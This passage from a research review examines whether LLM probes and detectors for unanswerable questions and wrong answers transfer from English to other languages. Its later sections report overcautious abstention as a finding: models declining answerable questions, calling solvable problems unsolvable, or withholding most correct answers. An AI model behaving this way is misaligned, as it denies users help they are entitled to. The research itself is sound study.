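2. They run each question through the model and record the activations **h** in one layer, usually at the question's last token (a word or part of a word).
3. They fit weights **v** and a constant *b* so that the score σ(**v** · **h** + *b*) is high for questions with one label and low for the rest. The model itself doesn't change.
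4. They apply the same **v** and *b* to the activations that the model produces for Khmer questions.

If the English probe does badly in Khmer, the Khmer activations either lack the information or encode it differently. A second probe, trained on labelled Khmer questions, can distinguish these cases because it does well only if the information is there.

Some studies report a probe's accuracy. Others report its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, or a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

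### Probes for false premises

Xiao and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the work on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters. They built three datasets:

- FreshQAParallel has questions with true and false premises in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. Annotators rewrote each English question to reverse its premise, GPT-4o translated the results, and linguists checked them.
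- SeaRefuse has questions about real and invented entities in the first five of those languages. Some of the unanswerable ones are real questions with an invented name swapped in, and GPT-4o wrote the others.
- TrueFalseMultiLang has true and false statements in English and seven other languages, including Spanish, German and Thai.

The probes detect false premises, invented names and false statements, not facts that a particular model can't recall. Annotators had to distinguish false premises from unexpected answers. Asking how many children Leonardo DiCaprio has involves no false premise, because the answer can be zero, but asking the age of his second child assumes he has at least two.

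Xiao and colleagues trained one probe for each layer and language, then tested it in all the other languages. Transfer between languages was best in the middle layers of Llama and in somewhat later layers of Qwen, and it worsened in the final layers of both. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was worst in layer 3 and best in layer 19. This fits the earlier finding that models often form an answer in English in their middle layers and convert it into the target language near the end.

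Even in the best layer, a probe trained on English dropped from 89% accuracy in English to 79% in Khmer. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Probes trained on Khmer lost less when applied to other languages, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features useful in low-resource languages also exist in high-resource ones, but not the reverse. Training in English relies on the weaker direction of transfer, from a high-resource language to lower-resource ones, though part of the difference may be that Khmer probes start from a lower accuracy and so have less accuracy to lose.

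### Aligning the activations of two languages

Some of the loss occurs because English and Khmer activations lie in different regions, even when they distinguish true from false premises in a similar way. Xiao and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which changes the model. The simpler one, mean shifting, moves each Khmer activation **x** by the difference between the average English activation **μ**ₑ and the average Khmer activation **μ**ₖ:

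**x**′ = **x** + (**μ**ₑ − **μ**ₖ)

Linear projection can also rotate and stretch the activations. It uses questions that exist in both languages, with their activations as the rows of two matrices, **X**ₑ and **X**ₖ, and finds the matrix **W** that best turns the Khmer rows into the English ones:

**W** = argmin ‖**X**ₑ − **X**ₖ**W**‖²

**x**′ = **xW**

There are fewer question pairs than numbers in each activation, so many matrices fit equally well. The standard method, the pseudo-inverse, gives the smallest one.

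Averaged over all languages, mean shifting closed much of the gap to same-language probes, and linear projection closed nearly all of it. The benefit depends heavily on the layer. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting raised accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% in layer 4, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% in layer 18, where the three languages already matched well. In the later layers, mean shifting worked about as well with averages from unrelated questions in each language, so it doesn't need translations. Linear projection needs translated pairs, but a few hundred were enough.

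With projection, probes trained on another language could outperform those trained on the language being tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer (88.2%) came from a Malay probe, and the best for Lao (86.6%) from a Thai one. Khmer probes also did better on English activations projected into the Khmer space than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the projection removes irrelevant detail. After projection, 87 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the English activations, down from 116.

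Projection would be riskier for facts that a model can recall only in English than for false premises. It makes the Khmer activation resemble the English activation for the same question, so an English probe would tend to give the same result as it does in English. That result is correct for a false premise, because the premise is false in both languages. But for a fact the model can recall only in English, the probe could wrongly indicate that the model can recall it in Khmer too.

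#### Training on translation alone

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to translate questions, using the English part of SeaRefuse and its translations. The data included neither answers nor labels showing which questions were answerable. After training on Khmer-to-English pairs, probes on Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.3% on average in the best layer and reached 88% accuracy on true and false premises. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised probe accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10%.

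Khmer-to-English training also helped Qwen in Chinese, one of its strongest languages. Its accuracy on SeaRefuse rose from 93.6% to 95.9% in Chinese and changed by less than half a point in the other four languages. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize a "self-defense" mechanism, in which unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards tied to the model's main languages, but they did not test this directly. Translation practice may instead align the languages better. Training only on translations of answerable questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

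### When replies don't reflect the signal

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use in its replies. To test this, Xiao and colleagues gave instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models false-premise questions, with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table shows the percentage of questions the models handled correctly in six of the eight languages.

| Model and prompt | English | Vietnamese | Malay | Thai | Khmer | Lao |
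|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no hint | 30.6 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| 7B, hint | 41.5 | 44.2 | 37.4 | 32.7 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| 72B, no hint | 58.5 | 61.9 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| 72B, hint | 72.1 | 68.0 | 73.5 | 67.3 | 44.9 | 38.1 |

The hint more than doubled the smaller model's score in Vietnamese but barely helped in Lao. The percentages fit a set of 147 questions; if so, the Lao score rose from one correct reply to three. In Khmer, the 7B model handled only 11.6% of questions correctly even with the hint, although an English-trained probe could correctly classify 79% of Khmer questions from the same model family's activations. A small model may be unable to turn what its activations contain into a good reply in a language it writes badly.

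Xiao and colleagues conclude that models underuse what they encode. But all of these questions had false premises, so a model that responded to the hint by objecting to every question would also have improved. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) included sound questions as well, though only in English. Its questions came from CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on false assumptions. When told to point out any false assumption, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% and 78%, so the instruction made it object more often without helping it distinguish false premises from sound ones.

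Wagner then used a probe to choose which 35% of the questions would get the instruction. Llama objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when the questions were chosen at random. This result is better evidence for Xiao and colleagues' conclusion than their own hint experiment, because it shows that the activations held information the model did not use on its own.

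### Detectors for wrong answers

A probe for unknown facts needs labels showing whether the model answers correctly in each language. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, collected such labels for four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For example, Llama-70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but answered incorrectly in the other three.

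On questions about capitals, the four models averaged 77% accuracy in English and 28% in Bengali. The AUROC of detectors trained and tested in the same language fell much less, from 80% in English to 71% in Bengali. The Bengali activations therefore contain useful information about the models' Bengali errors.

The researchers then trained detectors either on English alone or on all the languages together. The table gives the average AUROC for detectors that use the final layer's attention outputs. Each cell lists the scores for same-language, English-only and pooled training, in that order. The exam questions are multiple-choice and don't cover Urdu.

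| Questions | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 74 / 62 / 72 | 70 / 54 / 68 | 71 / 56 / 71 | 70 / 52 / 67 |
| Countries | 88 / 62 / 86 | 78 / 60 / 78 | 83 / 62 / 80 | 78 / 56 / 77 |
| Official languages | 86 / 67 / 84 | 84 / 54 / 80 | 80 / 60 / 77 | 86 / 52 / 82 |
| Science exams | 73 / 70 / 73 | 69 / 62 / 70 | 64 / 62 / 64 | – |
| Humanities exams | 73 / 69 / 73 | 66 / 60 / 65 | 62 / 60 / 62 | – |

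On the three sets of factual questions, English-trained detectors performed close to chance in Urdu and lost at least 12 points even in German. Pooled training, which used labelled examples from every language, almost restored the same-language results. This doesn't show that the languages share a signal, because a detector may have learned a partly separate rule for each one.

Datta and colleagues explain the failure with an example in which each activation is a single number. In English, wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean −5 and variance 1, and right answers follow one with mean 5, so a threshold at zero separates them almost perfectly. In Urdu, wrong answers have mean 10 and right answers have mean −10. They are just as easy to separate, but the English rule, which treats positive activations as right answers, gets almost every case wrong.

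Multiplying the Urdu numbers by about −0.5 would help here, but mean shifting would not, because the average is zero in both languages if right and wrong answers are equally common. Linear projection could learn this multiplier from translated questions if the model got the same questions right in both languages. If the outcomes differed on half the questions, the fitted multiplier would be close to zero and the signal would disappear.

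The example would give English-trained detectors an AUROC near 0% in Urdu, but the measured averages were between 52% and 56%. In most of these cases, the English rule was nearly useless in the other language rather than reversed.

The labels are also imperfect. An answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer, so a different spelling of a place name could count as an error. For questions about capitals, this rule agreed with human judgement on 90% of the English answers but only 80% to 82% of the answers in other languages. Noisy labels would lower all the scores, but they can't easily explain why pooled training did so much better than English training on the same test questions.

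#### English and Arabic

Transfer also varies between models. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compared six models on 772 questions about common misconceptions, in English and Arabic. Its detectors used attention patterns, the probabilities of the output words, and changes in activations from layer to layer. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
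|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 69.9 | 64.7 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| SILMA-9B | 70.0 | 78.9 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.3 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 71.5 | 79.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 59.7 |
| Aya-23-8B | 82.9 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 57.3 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English did as well in Arabic as one trained in Arabic, and for Aya-23 it did less than three points worse. Both are general multilingual models. For ALLaM, which was developed for Arabic and English, the English-trained detector fell to chance level in Arabic. For SILMA, an Arabic-focused version of Gemma, detectors scored below chance both from English to Arabic and from Arabic to English, so the signal may be partly reversed between the two languages, as in the example with normal distributions. Alansari and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of languages in the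 models' training data. But the six models also differ in size and design, so comparing them can't establish this, and transfer from Arabic to English was poor for Aya-23 even though it is a general multilingual model.

Before testing, the researchers rescaled the features to have the same distribution in English and Arabic, which helped the detectors adapt to the new language. Like mean shifting, this rescaling uses unlabelled examples from the target language. The test set had only about 190 questions, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

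### Different labels or different layers

Xiao and colleagues' probes mostly transferred, while Datta and colleagues' detectors mostly failed. One possible reason is that false premises and wrong answers are represented differently in the activations. Wagner's study supports this for English. A probe trained to separate answerable from unanswerable questions gave nearly the same average score to questions Gemma-2-2B answered correctly (0.90) and those it answered wrongly (0.86), but gave unanswerable questions an average of −0.90.

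The result was similar when Wagner left all the wrongly answered questions out of the training data. This suggests that it didn't arise because the training labels put all answerable questions, whether answered rightly or wrongly, in one class. By contrast, the model's confidence in its answer was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but barely differed between wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions. Even if every language shared a false-premise signal, it would be little help in predicting which factual questions in Bengali a model will get wrong.

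Probes can also score well at detecting unanswerable questions by picking up on their wording. On the dataset that Wagner used for this comparison, a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached an AUROC of 87%, compared with 97% to 99% for probes. On the Reddit questions, where the sound and unsound questions come from the same source, the word classifier reached 59% and trained probes reached 69% to 73%. SeaRefuse may have a similar weakness, because its answerable questions come from existing datasets while GPT-4o wrote many of the unanswerable ones. This is less of a problem for FreshQAParallel, because each question has a counterpart on the same topic.

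However, signals of wrong answers can also transfer. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on French questions, labelled by whether the model answered them correctly, and tested it in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The probe learned a weight for each layer and relied mainly on the middle ones. When applied before Qwen3-8B began to answer short factual questions, it had an AUROC of 73% in French, 71% in Spanish, 70% in English and 67% in Polish. Probes trained in the target language did no better in English, one point better in Spanish and six points better in Polish. The type of label therefore can't fully explain why Datta and colleagues' detectors failed.

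The choice of layer probably matters too. Datta and colleagues used the final layer, where Xiao and colleagues found that languages diverge again, and read it at the first token of the answer. For a question about a capital, that token is part of a name in German, Bengali or Urdu. For a multiple-choice question, it is usually a letter from A to D in any language. If the detectors depend on the form of the answer, they should transfer better on multiple-choice questions, and they did. In Bengali, training in English lowered the score by 15 points on capitals but by only 2 on science exams. But these comparisons differ in more than layer and question type, so this explanation needs a direct test.

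In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes in English and tested them in nine other languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Thai. They gave eight model configurations 3,000 mathematics problems in all ten languages. Each model attempted each problem five times in each language, and the probe predicted the share of correct attempts before the model wrote anything. In the other nine languages, English-trained probes still distinguished likely successes from likely failures, especially in the middle layers, but their predicted probabilities were less reliable. Pooling training examples across languages, while keeping the total number the same, reduced the calibration error by 38% to 69%, depending on the model. A ranking learned in English may therefore remain useful in Swahili, but the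 threshold for abstaining may need to change.

#### A shared signal or shared difficulty

A probe can transfer without detecting anything specific to the new language. A hard mathematics problem is hard in both English and Swahili, and an obscure fact may be unknown in both. Consider again the hypothetical 100 questions of which a model can answer 35 in both English and Bengali, 35 only in English, 5 only in Bengali and 25 in neither. Suppose that a probe applied to the Bengali questions perfectly indicates which ones the model can answer in English. It gives a high score to 35 of the 40 questions the model gets right in Bengali and a low score to 25 of the 60 it gets wrong. Its AUROC in Bengali is then

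(35/40 + 25/60) / 2 = 65%

This score is well above chance and not far below some of the scores for successful transfer. Yet the probe is wrong on all 35 facts that the model knows only in English. An average over all questions can't show whether a probe detects this kind of ignorance, so researchers would have to score it separately on questions whose answers the model knows in only one of the two languages.

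*MultiHaluDet* (2026) translated English questions and responses into French, Bengali and Amharic and kept the original labels. This lets researchers test whether a detector recognizes a false response in Amharic, but not whether it can predict the model's own errors in Amharic, because the model didn't write the Amharic responses.

### Why fine-tuning may not use a shared signal

A model trained in English to say "I don't know" may not learn to use its internal signal of not knowing, even if that signal works in every language. Fine-tuning reinforces any cue that predicts the right English reply, and some of those cues may exist only in English.

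A model can have an internal signal of not knowing that works in every language and still fail to abstain correctly outside English. Suppose two internal features each equal +1 for English questions the model can't answer and −1 for those it can. One works in every language, the other only in English. A model that learns to abstain whenever their sum is above zero will be perfect in English, where the sum is always +2 or −2. In Bengali, the shared feature still works, but the English one might stay at −1.5 whatever the question. The sum is then −0.5 for questions the model can't answer and −2.5 for those it can, so the model never abstains. If the English feature stayed at +1.5 instead, the model would always abstain. In both cases, a probe on the shared feature would be 100% accurate in Bengali.

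Models can also abstain for reasons that have little to do with what they know. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions sharply increased abstention in every model tested. When the researchers removed the option, the models answered most of those questions correctly. Training on English examples could strengthen the model's reaction to the question format without involving any internal signal of not knowing.

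A probe only shows that activations and labels go together. To find out whether part of an activation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named a real or an invented entity, and subtracted the average activation for the real ones from the average for the invented ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction **r**. While the model was answering, they replaced the activation **x** in one layer with

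**x**′ = **x** + *m***r**

In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a positive *m* made the model abstain more often and a negative *m* less often. Random directions had no such effect, so this direction influences abstention.

But adding the direction also increased abstention on questions about real entities, which the model should have answered. Itai and colleagues also derived directions from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests, and these affected abstention on the invented entities too, so the three directions seem to share a component. That component acts more like a general tendency to decline than a judgement about a particular fact. It resembles the single switch that Che and colleagues proposed to explain why models collapse into constant abstention. If English training mainly strengthens this tendency, and other languages share it, a model would say "I don't know" more often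 in Bengali without getting better at choosing when to say it.

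## What released and language-adapted models do

Researchers can also ask finished models, most of which learned mainly from English text, the same questions in several languages and record when they abstain. These tests show how the models behave, but not which part of their training is responsible. Meta hasn't published the exact training data for Llama 3, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes that model's data as a proprietary mix. If a model abstains well in Greek, the behavior may have transferred from English, or the developer may have included Greek examples of it. Poor abstention in Greek is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have learned to abstain in Greek or may simply be bad at the language.

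It is more informative to compare a general model with a version given extra training in Greek, because the two share most of their training history. But the extra training can change the model's knowledge, fluency and tendency to decline to answer all at once.

### Mathematics problems with no solution

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) includes two such adapted models in a study of mathematics problems. The study used ReliableMath, an English collection of 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions that lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. One unsolvable version gives the town of Aimeville 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents". Claude Sonnet 5 translated the collection into French and Greek. The researchers checked 100 translations in each language and found that 97 in French and 95 in Greek were accurate.

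Four of the six models are general-purpose: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The other two are versions of Llama adapted to French (French-Alpaca) and Greek (Llama-Krikri). The researchers tested these two only in English and the language each was adapted to. The standard prompt was to solve the problem step by step, and a second prompt also allowed the model to declare the problem unsolvable. Both were in the same language as the problem. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then judged whether each reply ended by treating the problem as solvable. It agreed with a human on 93 of 100 sampled replies.

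As with false premises, the right decision is the same in every language, so the study doesn't test whether a model can tell which facts it fails to recall in Greek.

#### The internal signal

The models were usually best at mathematics in English. Gemma solved 61.3% of the solvable problems in English, 55.6% in French and 56.5% in Greek, and Llama solved 23.3%, 15.0% and 14.4%. Probes trained to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones also scored highest in English for every model. Gemma, both Qwen models and Krikri had statistically significant leads of 2.8 to 7.9 AUROC points in English over Greek. Krikri's was the largest, even though it is the model adapted to Greek. The lead over French was significant only for Gemma and Qwen3-4B.

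Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained one probe per model on all its languages together. It was never significantly worse than a probe for a single language, and was significantly better in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and language. They conclude that the signal is largely the same in every language. However, like Datta and colleagues' pooled detectors, this probe was trained on labelled examples from every language, and on more examples in total. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues don't report how a probe trained only in English performs in Greek.

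#### When the models called a problem unsolvable

With the standard prompt, only the two Qwen models abstained often, on about 25% of the unsolvable problems. Both recognized more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than in English, and wrongly rejected fewer of the solvable ones in Greek. A general tendency to decline more often in Greek would have raised both rates, so the models seem to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems better in Greek, though the researchers don't report a significance test for the difference.

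The second prompt made every model abstain much more often. With it, Gemma and the Qwen models recognized a similar share of the unsolvable problems in all three languages, but they also wrongly called more solvable problems unsolvable in French and Greek than in English. These models therefore called problems unsolvable about as readily in each language, but less accurately outside English.

Llama-3.1-8B abstained much better in English than in French or Greek. Its French adaptation, French-Alpaca, abstained most in French, and its Greek adaptation, Krikri, abstained most in Greek, but each model's false abstentions also rose sharply in that language. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues suggest that adaptation lowered the threshold for abstaining in that language, which fits the general tendency to decline that Itai and colleagues found inside models. The adapted models had not become better at solving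 the problems. Krikri solved 14.7% in Greek, compared with 14.4% for the original Llama, and French-Alpaca solved 7.4% in French, compared with 15.0%.

The study counts any rejection of a solvable problem as a false abstention. But Krikri solves only about 15% of the solvable Greek problems, so it would probably have failed most of the solvable ones it rejects, as with Aya-23 and the Thai passages.

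#### Agreement between the probe and the reply

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues then compared the pooled probe's prediction with the verdict in the model's reply. They call the rate of agreement "faithfulness". The table shows it in percent for English, French and Greek, in that order.

| Model | All problems, both prompts | Unsolvable, standard prompt | Unsolvable, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.2 / 61.5 / 62.6 | 27.1 / 25.3 / 28.7 | 76.2 / 79.1 / 78.7 |
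| Qwen3-30B | 71.2 / 73.0 / 72.3 | 50.9 / 52.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 81.9 / 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1 / 72.8 / 72.8 | 48.4 / 53.2 / 53.5 | 77.3 / 81.5 / 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4 / 52.9 / 49.8 | 40.0 / 37.4 / 30.5 | 51.0 / 51.4 / 52.3 |
| French-Alpaca | 47.3 / 49.8 / – | 33.0 / 30.8 / – | 43.4 / 55.8 / – |
| Llama-Krikri | 50.0 / – / 51.0 | 37.5 / – / 27.3 | 41.3 / – / 55.6 |

The paper's main claim is that multilingual models are less faithful in English than in the other languages. Across all problems, this difference is significant only for Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B is significantly more faithful in English, and the other four results could be due to chance. On unsolvable problems with the second prompt, agreement is higher outside English for every model, but the difference is significant only for Qwen3-4B and the two adapted models.

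High agreement also doesn't mean the model is right. Krikri hardly ever abstained under the standard prompt, so its 37.5% agreement on unsolvable English problems must come almost entirely from problems the probe missed too.

Agreement can also rise just because a model abstains more. Suppose the probe flags 80% of the unsolvable problems, and the model abstains on a share *a* of them at random. They agree when both say "unsolvable" or both say "solvable", so

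agreement = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*

A model that never abstains would score 20%, and one that abstains at random 60% of the time would score 56%. Krikri's rise in Greek from 27.3% to 55.6% is about as large. The adapted models' greater faithfulness may therefore be another effect of their tendency to abstain.

### Confidence across many languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* covers eight model families and more than 100 languages. The calibration figures given earlier for Llama 3 are its results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an exam in English and 14 other languages. Most of the languages not covered by the exam come from a separate reading test. The table shows the exam results in percent.

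| Model | Calibration error: English | Other languages | AUROC: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

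Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, whereas many of the models in earlier experiments were overconfident. Its average confidence in the other languages was 34.5%, but it answered 41.2% of the questions correctly. If a developer made it abstain whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would withhold 25.7% of its correct answers in English, 78.8% in the other languages, and 92.3% in Japanese alone. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. The same English threshold could therefore make one model abstain too often and another too rarely.

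Lowering the threshold would only partly help Llama 3, because outside English its confidence differs little between right and wrong answers. Its confidence averaged 68.0% on right answers and 44.2% on wrong ones in English, but 37.8% and 31.5% in the other languages.

#### Problems with the calibration figures

Some of the reported calibration errors are impossible under the standard definition, because the square of the calibration error can't exceed the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Mistral's Brier score in Hindi is 6.2%, so its calibration error can be at most 25%, but the reported error is 39.8%, possibly because the calculation gave every confidence bin equal weight, however few answers it contained.

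The same mistake could explain why Llama 3 has an error of 41.9% in Chinese, where its accuracy and average confidence are both about 23%. The fivefold gap between English and other languages may therefore be exaggerated. AUROC doesn't use bins, so this mistake doesn't affect it, and it is still higher in English for every model.

Trouble with the answer format probably adds to the calibration gap between English and other languages. Llama 3's average confidence in Japanese was 24.0%. If the probabilities of the four options added up to 100%, the highest would be at least 25%, so some of the probability must have gone to words other than the option letters. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, while guessing among the options would give about 25%, so it must usually have produced something other than an option letter. These problems can't explain the whole gap, because Llama 3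 was also less well calibrated outside English on open-ended questions.

#### Confidence before the final layer

To find where confidence becomes miscalibrated, the researchers applied the model's output step to each layer in turn and recorded the probability of the model's final answer. In English, Llama 3's calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in the late-intermediate layers, from about layer 24 of 32, and then worsened. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer reduced the reported error by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi.

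Abstention also requires a layer to separate right answers from wrong ones. The best-calibrated intermediate layer did this better than the last layer in Llama 3 but not in Aya. On the exam, Llama 3's AUROC was 71.4% at the best-calibrated layer and 64.1% at the last layer, while Aya's was 66.7% and 68.3%.

The study attributes the poor signal in the last layer to training centred on English. It doesn't compare any model before and after instruction tuning, so it can't show whether that step caused the problem. Its comparison of two Qwen models suggests that the earlier training on raw text matters too. The gap in calibration error between English and other languages was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, whose training text covered 29 languages, and 1.6 points for Qwen3, whose training text covered 119. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text overall. Huang and colleagues did compare models before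 and after tuning, but their tuning data covered several languages, so their results don't isolate the effect of English.

### Common misconceptions in five languages

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller differences in truthfulness between languages than the researchers had expected. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, for example about what happens to an earthworm cut in half. Professional translators translated the questions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque.

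The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models and six base models, which have learned only to continue text. A separate model, trained for the purpose, judged whether each reply was truthful. For the base models, another model also judged whether each reply was informative. The table gives the average percentages.

| Models and measure | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
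| Instruction-tuned, truthful | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Base, truthful | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Base, informative | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |

The gap between languages depends on the model. Gemma-2-27B scored 84.0% in English and 73.1% in Basque, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.0% and 40.6%. Human reviewers who checked Gemma's replies to 100 of the questions found them about equally truthful in English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician, at 71% to 73%. A model can therefore resist misconceptions almost as well in some other languages as in English. But Spanish, Catalan and Galician are closely related, and many of the questions are about the United States.

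The tuned models seldom gave uninformative replies, so these scores mostly reflect the answers they gave. The base models provide better evidence about abstention. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the prompt included it as the reply to a question about the square root of a banana. The researchers translated the whole prompt into each language, so the models always had an example of declining in the language of the question. Even so, the base models gave uninformative replies 6% of the time in English, 15% to 19% in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, and 6.5% in Basque.

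The base models appear more truthful in Spanish than in English because more of their Spanish replies are uninformative, and an uninformative reply can count as truthful. In the human check, 36% of Llama-3-70B's English replies and 58% of its Spanish ones were truthful, but 2% of the English replies and 33% of the Spanish ones were uninformative. If all the uninformative replies counted as truthful, 34% of the English replies and 25% of the Spanish ones were both truthful and informative.

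In Basque, replies such as "no comment" were almost absent, and the base models often repeated the misconceptions. For example, all of them replied that an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms. They were least truthful in Basque and so should have declined most often there, but they declined about as rarely as in English. An example of the phrase in Basque was evidently not enough to make them use it. The Spanish results don't show that the models declined the right questions, because Calvo Figueras and colleagues didn't check whether the models would otherwise have got those questions wrong.

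### Anthropic's tests of factual honesty

System cards, in which developers report a model's test results, can provide evidence about stronger models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card (February 2026), Anthropic tested the model's factual honesty in 12 languages. The questions came from ECLeKTic, a Google dataset based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Anthropic asked each question only in the language of its article. The main measure was the net score, also called effective reliability, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

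When it could reason at length before answering, Opus 4.6 had the highest net score of the Claude models tested. A setting that encouraged even more reasoning produced more right answers but a slightly lower net score, so wrong answers must have risen by more than right ones. The card's text doesn't give results for individual languages.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for this later model. On the same 12-language test, the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%. That leaves 32.7% right, so about 73% of the answers it gave were correct. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's set of difficult English questions, it was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time, so about 69% of its answers were correct.

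Mythos Preview therefore abstained about four times as often on the multilingual test as on the English one, and the answers it gave were about as reliable. This pattern would appear if the model adjusted how often it abstained to what it knew in each language. But the two tests use different questions, and the multilingual one includes English among its 12 languages. The others, which include Hebrew, Hindi and Korean, all have far more text online than a language such as Yoruba. The model could also guess too often in one language without this being visible in the average over all 12.

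Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, measures abstention on factual questions with one benchmark. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The card does not break these results down by language, so it is unclear whether the change was the same in every language. The card also says that Anthropic's automated behaviour audit gives too little weight to problems that arise more readily in languages other than English.

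The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the first in which Anthropic compared accuracy in English with accuracy in several low-resource languages. The company's *Multilingual support* page lists its current models' exam scores in other languages as percentages of their English scores. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model declines the remaining questions or gets them wrong.

ECLeKTic would allow a closer test of abstention because it also contains translations of each question. A researcher could ask about a fact from a Hebrew-only article in both Hebrew and English, and check whether the model abstains in the language where it can't recall the answer.

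## English-only and multilingual training for related behaviours

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of English training, unlike tests of released models. Researchers have run such experiments on toxic language, safety refusals and instruction following. They train a model in English and test it in other languages, sometimes comparing it with a copy trained in several languages. Other researchers have tried to make a model's knowledge more consistent across languages. If that worked, labels showing which questions a model can answer in English would also be more accurate for other languages.

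### Toxic language

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make models produce less toxic text, such as insults and threats. They trained the models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, an early multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because the training adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

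The training carried over because mGPT uses some of the same neurons to produce toxic text in different languages. Li and colleagues found 36 of them, out of 196,608, using only English text. Several raise the probability of related words in many languages at once. DPO had turned down these neurons, and turning down all 36 by hand lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The training helped least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data.

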